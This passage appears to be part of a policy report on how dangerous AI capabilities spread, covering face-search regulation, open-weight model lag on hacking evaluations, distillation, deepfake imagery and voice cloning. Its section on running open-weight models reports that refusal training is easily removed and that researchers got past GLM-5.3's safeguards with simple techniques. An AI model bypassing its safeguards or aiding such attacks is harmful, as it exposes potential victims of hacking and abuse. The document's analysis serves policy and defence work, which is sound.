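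The British case shows how long it can take just to settle jurisdiction. UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled Clearview's fine because the company's customers were foreign government agencies. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) largely reversed that ruling. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), but Clearview won permission to appeal before that decision.

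The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the judges had to consider whether Clearview itself monitors people and whether work for foreign governments exempts it. The campaign group Privacy International argued that only governments can claim such an exemption. More than four years after the fine, the courts had not decided whether Clearview's conduct justified it.

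Clearview seems to fear a deletion order more than the fine. It argued that such an order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is plausible, because it is difficult to remove everyone from one country and keep the rest when a photograph rarely shows where the person in it lives. In Illinois, Clearview agreed only to keep trying to filter out pictures taken in or uploaded from the state. Such a filter would miss an Illinois resident's holiday photographs from Florida.

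Canadian courts have also weighed these orders against free expression. A British Columbia court upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025 an Alberta judge found part of Alberta's restriction on using publicly available information unconstitutional. Clearview was still pursuing appeals in Canada and the UK that autumn, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

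### Using the results

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in May 2019, and other American cities followed. Officers could easily get around these bans by asking a neighbouring department to run a search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had both done so, and that Austin's officers had received results from at least 13 searches since the city's ban in 2020. They would probably have run far more with their own software.

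City bans do not bind federal agencies either. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media obtained a leaked document listing the surveillance tools available across ICE. The tools include apps that can identify someone from their face, according to *clearview*, a collection of Cushing and Masnick's posts on the company.

Other rules leave the search legal but limit how police may use the results. Detroit agreed to such rules in June 2024 to settle the lawsuit over Robert Williams's wrongful arrest. Its officers may no longer arrest someone because of a face match alone, or put the matched person in a photo lineup without other evidence. The second rule addresses the danger that Argueta and colleagues measured, that a witness will pick out the closest lookalike the software found. It still lets investigators use a match as a lead, which preserves most of the benefit to them.

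Such limits depend on someone finding out about the search. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. After epicenter.works filed a complaint, the data protection authority ruled the search unlawful, according to the group's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The woman whom Miami police identified with Clearview could hardly have complained in time, because even her lawyer did not know about the search.

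The US has no general federal law on face recognition, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power to act against unfair business practices. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC found that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of them. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any software developed from them.

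The order had little direct effect because Rite Aid had stopped using the system three years earlier, was already bankrupt when it settled, and closed its last shops in 2025. But other retailers could learn from the case which precautions the FTC expected, such as testing the software's accuracy and controlling photo quality. The order applied only to Rite Aid, and Madison Square Garden has continued to use face recognition in New York.

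### Asking to be removed

California gives residents the right to see the data a company holds about them and to have it deleted. Fewer than a thousand people used these rights with Clearview in two years. California has about 39 million residents, so that is fewer than one in 39,000.

Few people use their right to opt out, partly because they have to know that Clearview exists. Its settlement with the ACLU required it to spend $50,000 on advertising its opt-out form in Illinois, or about 0.4 cents for each resident. People also have to upload a photograph of themselves to a company they do not trust, although the settlement forbids Clearview to use it for anything else. In Illinois the request blocks a person's face from search results, including those that police see, but Clearview has to keep recognising the face to block it.

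Clearview has since extended its opt-out to other states whose laws required it, including Virginia. Hamilton notes that New York was not yet among them, although its state senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026. In January 2026 California opened a website where residents can send one deletion request to every registered data broker. The site identifies people by details such as names and email addresses, which a gallery of faces may not contain.

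Deletion can still help someone with a reason to hide, such as a woman whose former partner is looking for her, but she would have to find every face search service and ask each one to remove her. If a thousand people leave a gallery of billions, everyone else is as easy to find as before.

### Chatbots trained not to name people

Some AI developers restricted face identification without waiting for a law. Before OpenAI released GPT-4's ability to interpret pictures in September 2023, it trained the model to refuse requests to name people from their faces. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of the time and never gave a correct name. The restriction also affected blind people who used GPT-4 through an app called Be My Eyes, which stopped describing faces to them even though some wanted to know what the people around them looked like.

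Anthropic took a similar approach. In instructions published in 2024, it told its Claude models to respond as if "completely face blind". Claude could use a name written in a caption or on a badge, but was not supposed to infer one from the person's features.

It is uncertain how consistently the chatbots of late 2026 refuse. These documents are weak evidence because developers have replaced the models covered several times, and a refusal rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

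The refusals also probably did little to protect strangers, because a chatbot without a gallery can name only people whose labelled pictures appeared often in its training data, mostly celebrities and politicians. Refusals matter more once a chatbot can browse the web, because it could then upload a snapshot to PimEyes and read the linked pages, as the Harvard students' software did. Someone whose chatbot refuses can still do those steps by hand.

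### Did the law keep face search small?

The laws have so far failed to keep people's photographs out of galleries, if that was their purpose. Anyone can still pay €32.90 to search for a stranger. But PimEyes is a tiny firm, and Clearview may sell only to governments and their contractors. Google, Instagram and the iPhone, which reach billions of people, still offer no way to name a stranger from a photograph. It is unclear how much of this is due to the law.

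BIPA does not explain Google's original decision very well. Google had withheld its system by 2011, four years before users sued Facebook under the law, and Eric Schmidt talked about what people would find creepy. The law better explains Facebook's decision, because the suit was already under way in early 2017, when a Facebook engineer demonstrated face identification with a smartphone on his baseball cap.

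Meta's recent behaviour suggests that legal risk can delay such a product but may not prevent it. By 2024 the company had agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users and $1.4 billion to the state of Texas over face recognition. It nevertheless kept developing Name Tag, the feature that would identify people through its glasses. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that WIRED found code for the feature in the app that controls the glasses. Meta had added core parts as early as January 2026 but did not appear to have switched it on.

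Meta removed the code a day after WIRED discovered it, when the app was on 50 million phones (Constantin 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). No court had ordered it to. An internal memo reported by the New York Times had suggested launching while likely critics were busy with other things, so Meta was evidently worried about publicity as well as lawsuits. It has not clearly abandoned the idea. In August it published a patent on glasses that recognise people and assemble video highlights of an evening (Cox 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). In September a new lawsuit accused it of extracting face data from Facebook and Instagram photographs for such a system (Kimery 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*).

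PimEyes has had much less to lose. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg began questioning the company in 2021 and opened proceedings for a fine in December 2022, a year after the current owner announced his purchase. The sales of the brand, first to the Seychelles company and then through Dubai, put the business out of easy reach of European regulators while it kept its European customers, though the sales may have had ordinary commercial reasons.

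A penalty deters a company roughly in proportion to what a court can take from it. Meta has offices, advertisers and billions of dollars within reach of American judges, so it has to weigh the penalty for every face it processes without consent. A company with a dozen people, a website and an owner in Dubai does not face the same risk. The law, along with companies' concern for their reputations, has therefore probably helped keep face search out of the most popular apps. It has hardly affected a stalker who is willing to find PimEyes and pay for a month's subscription.

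## How far open-weight language models trail the frontier

Nineteen months passed between DeepFace and the first free face models of similar accuracy. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cost far more to train, but free ones now match the best paid ones from a few months earlier. These free models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. Closed models are available only through their developers' services. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from two to ten months, partly because the estimates measure different things.

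The lag matters a great deal for hacking because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before attackers can download similar ones.

### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, scored 149.7. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

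A small difference in score can change the estimated lag a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 instead, and its lag would have been more than eight months. The uncertainty range for its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, although some of that uncertainty would shift other models' scores too. An average over several models is more reliable than the figure for any one model. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it reported four months for the period since January, or about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

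The measured lag also depends on the end date used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures the lag as of the day each model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 days |
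| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Around July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until another developer releases a stronger open-weight model. The lag measured on release day is therefore always lower than the average over the whole period, even if both come from the same scores. The five lags in the table show no steady trend.

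### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models trail closed ones by less on tests whose questions are public. A 2026 comparison covering 17 tests, nine public and eight private, measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each score level. The levels were usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, or on closely similar material.

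The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar pattern when it tested GLM-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai had released the model in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved 75% of problems in a public collection of software faults, against 81% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests also differ in difficulty, so secrecy may not explain all of the difference between the two gaps. But on a software test of its own that it considered uncontaminated, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 well below even the older Opus 4.6.

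Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions from leaking, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and that access could have raised its scores and made other developers look further behind. An estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be slightly too long, but four months is probably too short for work that doesn't resemble any published test.

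The lag also varies by skill, so a single number hides differences. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

These estimates all date the frontier from the release of a closed model. But a company finishes training a model before it sells it, and may keep a stronger one for its own use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The face search that Google withheld was an extreme case of this. The lag between a frontier actor first having an ability and the public being able to download it is therefore longer than any of these figures, and only the companies know by how much.

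### Hacking ability in July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

The first kind consists of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen are within reach of someone with technical training but little experience of security, and eight require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

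In the second kind of test, a model must plan and carry out an entire attack on a simulated network without help. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

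The two results together give AISI's figure of four to seven months. Its internal tests in 2025 gave six to ten months, so open-weight models have gained on the leaders. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. An attacker who can direct the model from one step to the next would care mostly about the short tasks, where the lag is four months, but one who wants the model to carry out the whole attack would care about the simulated networks, where the lag is almost seven. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so finishing one is easier than breaking into a well-run company.

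CAISI's tests also put GLM-5.2 four months behind. Its predecessor, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind in another comparison, which rated tasks by how long they take human professionals. But when the leaders improve quickly, a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both closed models that had appeared only two months earlier.

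Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could run V4-Pro on about 70 networks for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck or when the attacker would accept any of many badly protected victims, but they do not help with a step that the model can never complete.

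### Did the lag grow by October?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

In October, Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, named GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model on an index of hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165) from April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

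Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is longer than AISI's range mostly because it counts to October rather than to the open-weight model's release. It compares the best open-weight model available in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with the closed models of March and April. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the first closed models to pass its score came out in April, so the lag at release was between four and five months. Measured that way, the lag had hardly changed since GLM-5.2.

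### A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

The case of Mythos Preview tests whether such lags can predict anything. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability. It therefore gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

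If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against relying on this, because it had measured the lag using models released up to February. It wrote that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The warning was reasonable because Mythos Preview's hacking scores were about seven months ahead of the trend that earlier models had followed, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight developers had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend and had not made a similar jump, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, until March to June 2027.

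GLM-5.3 arrived much closer to the early date. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it too can build complete attacks on its own, and concluded that the models they had expected "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result as a near match. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open releases are dangerous, but other testers also found the model strong. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking in September, according to Fasano and colleagues. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading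 models did better.

The forecast was roughly right if a near match counts. If the open-weight model has to equal Mythos Preview's score of 165, GLM-5.3 fell 5 points short, which is also the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. No other open-weight model had reached 165 by late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November and matched Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability. It may well be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but we can't tell from a general index. One successful forecast also doesn't show that the next jump will spread as fast.

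By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 on the same hacking index. Defenders with access to them had a new advantage, but attackers could already download a model close to the one that had caused alarm in April.

### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone with a good internet connection can download GLM-5.3, but few people own a computer that can run it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives its size as 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors at a precision of one byte per parameter. At that precision, GLM-5.3's weights alone would fill between 320 and 700 gigabytes of memory. A top gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so holding the weights would take at least ten cards and perhaps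 22.

A small group can instead rent a server with eight such processors. This would cost $16 an hour at the hourly rate of $2 per processor assumed earlier for training a face model, and probably more for the newest types. The group could also pay a hosting company for each request, as AISI did in its tests, and would then need no technical setup. The hosting company can see its customers' requests and close their accounts, but nobody can monitor a model that runs on an attacker's own machines.

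The hardware needed to run a capable model becomes easier to own over time. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Here the access effect lowers the cost of running a model as well as training one. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would run on a gaming computer by about April 2027. That date is quite uncertain because the one-year figure describes general performance. Open-weight models also fell further behind on AISI's tests when they had to sustain a long attack, which may be even harder for a small model.

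Anyone who runs an open-weight model also controls its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and those who sell closed models add separate software that monitors and blocks conversations. This software is not included with the weights, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo the training easily. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack and mentioned no bad purpose. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. People willing to modify the model don't need such techniques, because they can remove the refusals altogether.

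### Who can afford to train one

Small groups such as NtechLab and the OpenFace team trained good face models themselves, and the computing needed to train a strong one now costs about $1,500. If one group had kept its model private, another could have trained a replacement.

No small group has trained a leading language model in this way. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that would cost $58 million, nearly 40,000 times as much as the face model. The true cost may be several times lower on newer processors, but this figure also leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at $65 billion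 by July, according to CAISI.

Small groups therefore depend on a few well-funded companies to give such models away. They can adapt a released model for much less than it costs to train one, but they cannot replace the companies that supply them. Most of the strongest releases in 2026 came from Chinese companies, especially Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In early December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. A closed model had first reached Ergo's score 177 days before, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. On Raschka's measure, the lag would have been almost three months longer without the Chinese releases. Ergo had been out for only two days, so the difference would have been larger a week earlier.

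Developers of open-weight models can stop releasing them at any time. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 for anyone to download but offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own service. Alibaba gives away some of its Qwen models and sells access to others. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, the lag would start to grow, although the models they had already released would remain in circulation. By contrast, a few companies could not have stopped the spread of face models after about 2015 by withholding their own.

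This dependence has not made language models spread more slowly than face identification, where a free model took up to 34 months to match Google's FaceNet. The companies that release language models can afford to gather text and buy computing on a large scale, so their users do not have to wait until training becomes cheap. The lag depends on how quickly the richest followers catch up and whether they release their models.

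### What distillation contributes

One way to catch up is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and saves its answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more probable. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. If the teacher answers question *x* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the student's loss is

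*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. This is the same kind of loss that DeepFace used for naming the people in its training photographs, except that the correct label is now whatever the teacher wrote.

Distillation gives the student worked examples of difficult tasks, so its developer does not have to pay experts to write them or find good solutions by trial and error, both of which are expensive parts of the later stages of training. It saves less on the first stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from vast amounts of text, because a student must already be fairly capable to learn from an expert's answers. The later stages can improve a model a lot by themselves. Z.ai attributes every improvement in GLM-5.3 to them and says the model has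 the same base as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. This does not show whether any of the training examples came from a competitor's model.

There is little evidence that the leading Chinese models depend on distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale. That was probably enough time to collect answers for a last round of training, but too little for GPT-5.5 to have shaped the whole model.

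By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing to train as GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower. Distillation could explain some of the difference in computing, but so could better training methods that developers found in the six months between the two models. The estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative.

The more open-weight developers rely on distillation, the more a closed developer can slow them by restricting access to its models, because distillation requires collecting those models' answers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.ai would have struggled to collect its answers, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within five months. Either Z.ai did not need distillation or a weaker model's answers were enough. GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, scored only 3 points below Mythos Preview on the hacking index.

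### What attackers use AI for

Tests measure what a model can do for a skilled tester, but criminals may not need or want that capability. Sanabria (2026), a security specialist, accepts in a sceptical article, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that attackers were using AI by September to write more convincing fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. But he had seen little sign that they commonly used it to discover unknown flaws. He thought they had no reason to while many organisations still had not repaired flaws that had been public for years.

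GLM-5.3 may have changed that by making harder attacks cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model produced working attacks on six releases of a popular web browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that the browser's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. Researchers at Epoch AI ran the experiment, and it does not show that any criminal has done the same.

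In October, organisations disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats that month as when the risk from AI began to materialise, and notes a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. But more disclosures do not necessarily mean more harm, and they do not show whether any attackers were using open-weight models. Defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, and attackers lose any flaw that defenders repair first. Lambert's best guess was that people were working faster behind the scenes to repair the internet's software.

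## Which other dangerous capabilities have the same ingredients

A small group can build a face search from free parts, but a group that wants a strong language model has to wait for a rich company to give one away. Other dangerous capabilities lie between these cases, or depend on things that nobody can download. The history of face identification suggests seven questions to ask about each one.

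| Capability | Method public? | Training data public? | Compute a small group needs | Who releases models? | Anything physical? | Performance ceiling? | Can victims defend themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face identification | Yes | Yes | About $1,500 to train a model | Universities and companies | No, but it needs a gallery | Yes, for clear portraits | Hardly |
| Fake sexual imagery | Yes | Yes | One gaming graphics card | Companies, and users who adapt their models | No | Yes, and even crude fakes do harm | Hardly |
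| Cloned voices | Yes | Partly | One graphics card | Companies and volunteers | No | Yes, once a clone fools most listeners | Partly, by checking who is calling |
| Hacking | Partly | Partly | About $16 an hour to run a released model, tens of millions of dollars to train one | A few companies, mostly Chinese | No | For a fixed target, but not for speed or scale | Yes, by repairing flaws first |
| Biological design | Mostly | Mostly | Tens of thousands of dollars to train a model | Universities and companies | Yes: a laboratory, materials and skill | Unclear | Very little |

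### Fake sexual imagery

In late 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting videos in which software had put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. By mid-January 2018, other users had turned the technique into an easy-to-use program called FakeApp, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. Because an individual started it, no large laboratory had a lead to keep.

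DeepNude, an app that replaced a woman's clothes in a photograph with an invented naked body, came out on 23 June 2019. According to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, an anonymous programmer built it on pix2pix, free image-conversion software that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed in 2017. He trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs and charged $50 for the full version. He had started learning the basics of AI only about two years before. DeepNude came out 18 to 29 months after pix2pix, similar to the 23 months between DeepFace and FindFace.

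The programmer withdrew DeepNude after four days. He had told Vice that somebody else would build such an app within a year if he did not. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 services of this kind and over 1,700 that make fakes to order for a fee. Withdrawing the app did not keep the capability off the market, although these counts don't show how soon a replacement appeared.

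General image generators spread faster. In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which could draw almost anything a user described but ran only on OpenAI's computers. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Training data were no obstacle, because large public collections of web images such as LAION-5B contain pornography and intimate pictures of people who never agreed to their use, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

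Users can adapt such a model to one person's appearance cheaply with a technique called low-rank adaptation. If *W* is one of the model's tables of parameters, the user leaves it unchanged and trains two much narrower tables, *B* and *A*. The software then uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and *B* and *A* are eight numbers wide, the user trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that training an adaptation to depict a particular person takes about 20 pictures of them, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The researchers found almost 35,000 public adaptations that depict identifiable people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women. Their count excludes anything people shared privately,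 and the number of downloads does not show how many images each user made.

The targets seem to have changed because one ordinary photograph can now be enough. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a board on the website 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% showed non-celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of that difference arises because the earlier researchers studied a site that allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted the pictures was also wrong about 12% of the time. Still, people on the board asked for fakes of non-celebrities nearly three times as often as fakes of celebrities, and many seemed to want pictures of someone they knew.

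Most of the videos were made with Wan, an open-weight model, and the Stable Diffusion family was the largest source of images. A small number of people made most of the images and videos for everyone else, and the most active of them posted 780 items. Someone without a graphics card or any technical skill could ask them to make one.

Large companies did not show the restraint here that Google and Facebook had shown with face search. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 a day on the 4chan board. The figures are not directly comparable, because a "sexualised" image may show someone in a bikini. But the gap is so large that a popular company's decision to allow such images probably affects more people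 than the free models do, although the free models matter more to a determined abuser whom every company has refused.

Potential victims can do little to protect themselves except keep all their pictures private. Better detection would not solve the problem either, since Ding and colleagues describe serious harm even from the unrealistic fakes of the 2010s. The technology therefore became dangerous well before it was close to as good as it could get.

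### Cloned voices

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia and Zhang, 2018) described a Google system that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Its first network turns the recording into an embedding. That network is trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker, which is the voice equivalent of face verification. A second network uses the embedding and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. A third converts the spectrogram into sound.

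Google published a voice-cloning method in June 2018 without any code. Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium, then built a version that anyone could download. Jemine knew of no earlier public version when writing the thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019), and defended it in late June 2019, about 12 months after Google published the method. Free versions of the method's separate parts already existed, which made the job easier. As with Carnegie Mellon's OpenFace, a working copy did not necessarily match the original's quality.

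OpenAI's experience with voice cloning was similar to Google's with face search. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that the company had tried it with a few partners but would not release it widely because of the risk of misuse. By then the start-up ElevenLabs had been offering voice cloning to the public for over a year. It opened a test version on 23 January 2023, the day it announced $2 million in funding, according to Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Within days, Vice found, 4chan users appeared to be using it to imitate celebrities, including Emma Watson, saying racist things.

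A company that runs a service can at least shut out a customer. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 ElevenLabs suspended the user who had made a fake recording of President Joe Biden, though the recording was already public. Some companies' checks before cloning a voice remain weak. *Alania-2* (2026) acknowledges that, for instant clones, the Turkish service it describes relies entirely on users' statements that the speaker has consented.

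Nobody can suspend the user of a downloaded voice-cloning model. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) lists free programs that can clone a voice with a few minutes of speech and a few hours on one graphics processor. In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released a free model that needs only three seconds of speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports that its clones resembled the original speakers more closely than those of ElevenLabs in all ten languages tested. The larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Alibaba trained it on over 5 million hours of speech, far more than a small group could easily collect, but people can use the model without those recordings.

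Microsoft announced voice cloning from three seconds of speech in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023). In June 2024 it reported in *VALL-E 2* (2024) that the cloned speech had reached human quality. If the Qwen model is equally good, free models matched that quality within 19 months. The companies used different tests, so the lag is approximate.

Better voice cloning may not help fraudsters much, because existing clones already often fool listeners. In an experiment cited in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), listeners recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time they took a clone for the real person. But people can protect themselves from a cloned voice more easily than from a face search. Someone who gets an alarming call from a supposed relative can hang up and ring the relative back, if they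 remember to do so in an emergency. OpenAI also advised banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity.

### Biological design

Biological design models propose new proteins or other molecules, which researchers mostly want for medicines. Someone could also use these models to design something harmful. Many of them build on software that predicts the shapes of proteins, the best known being Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

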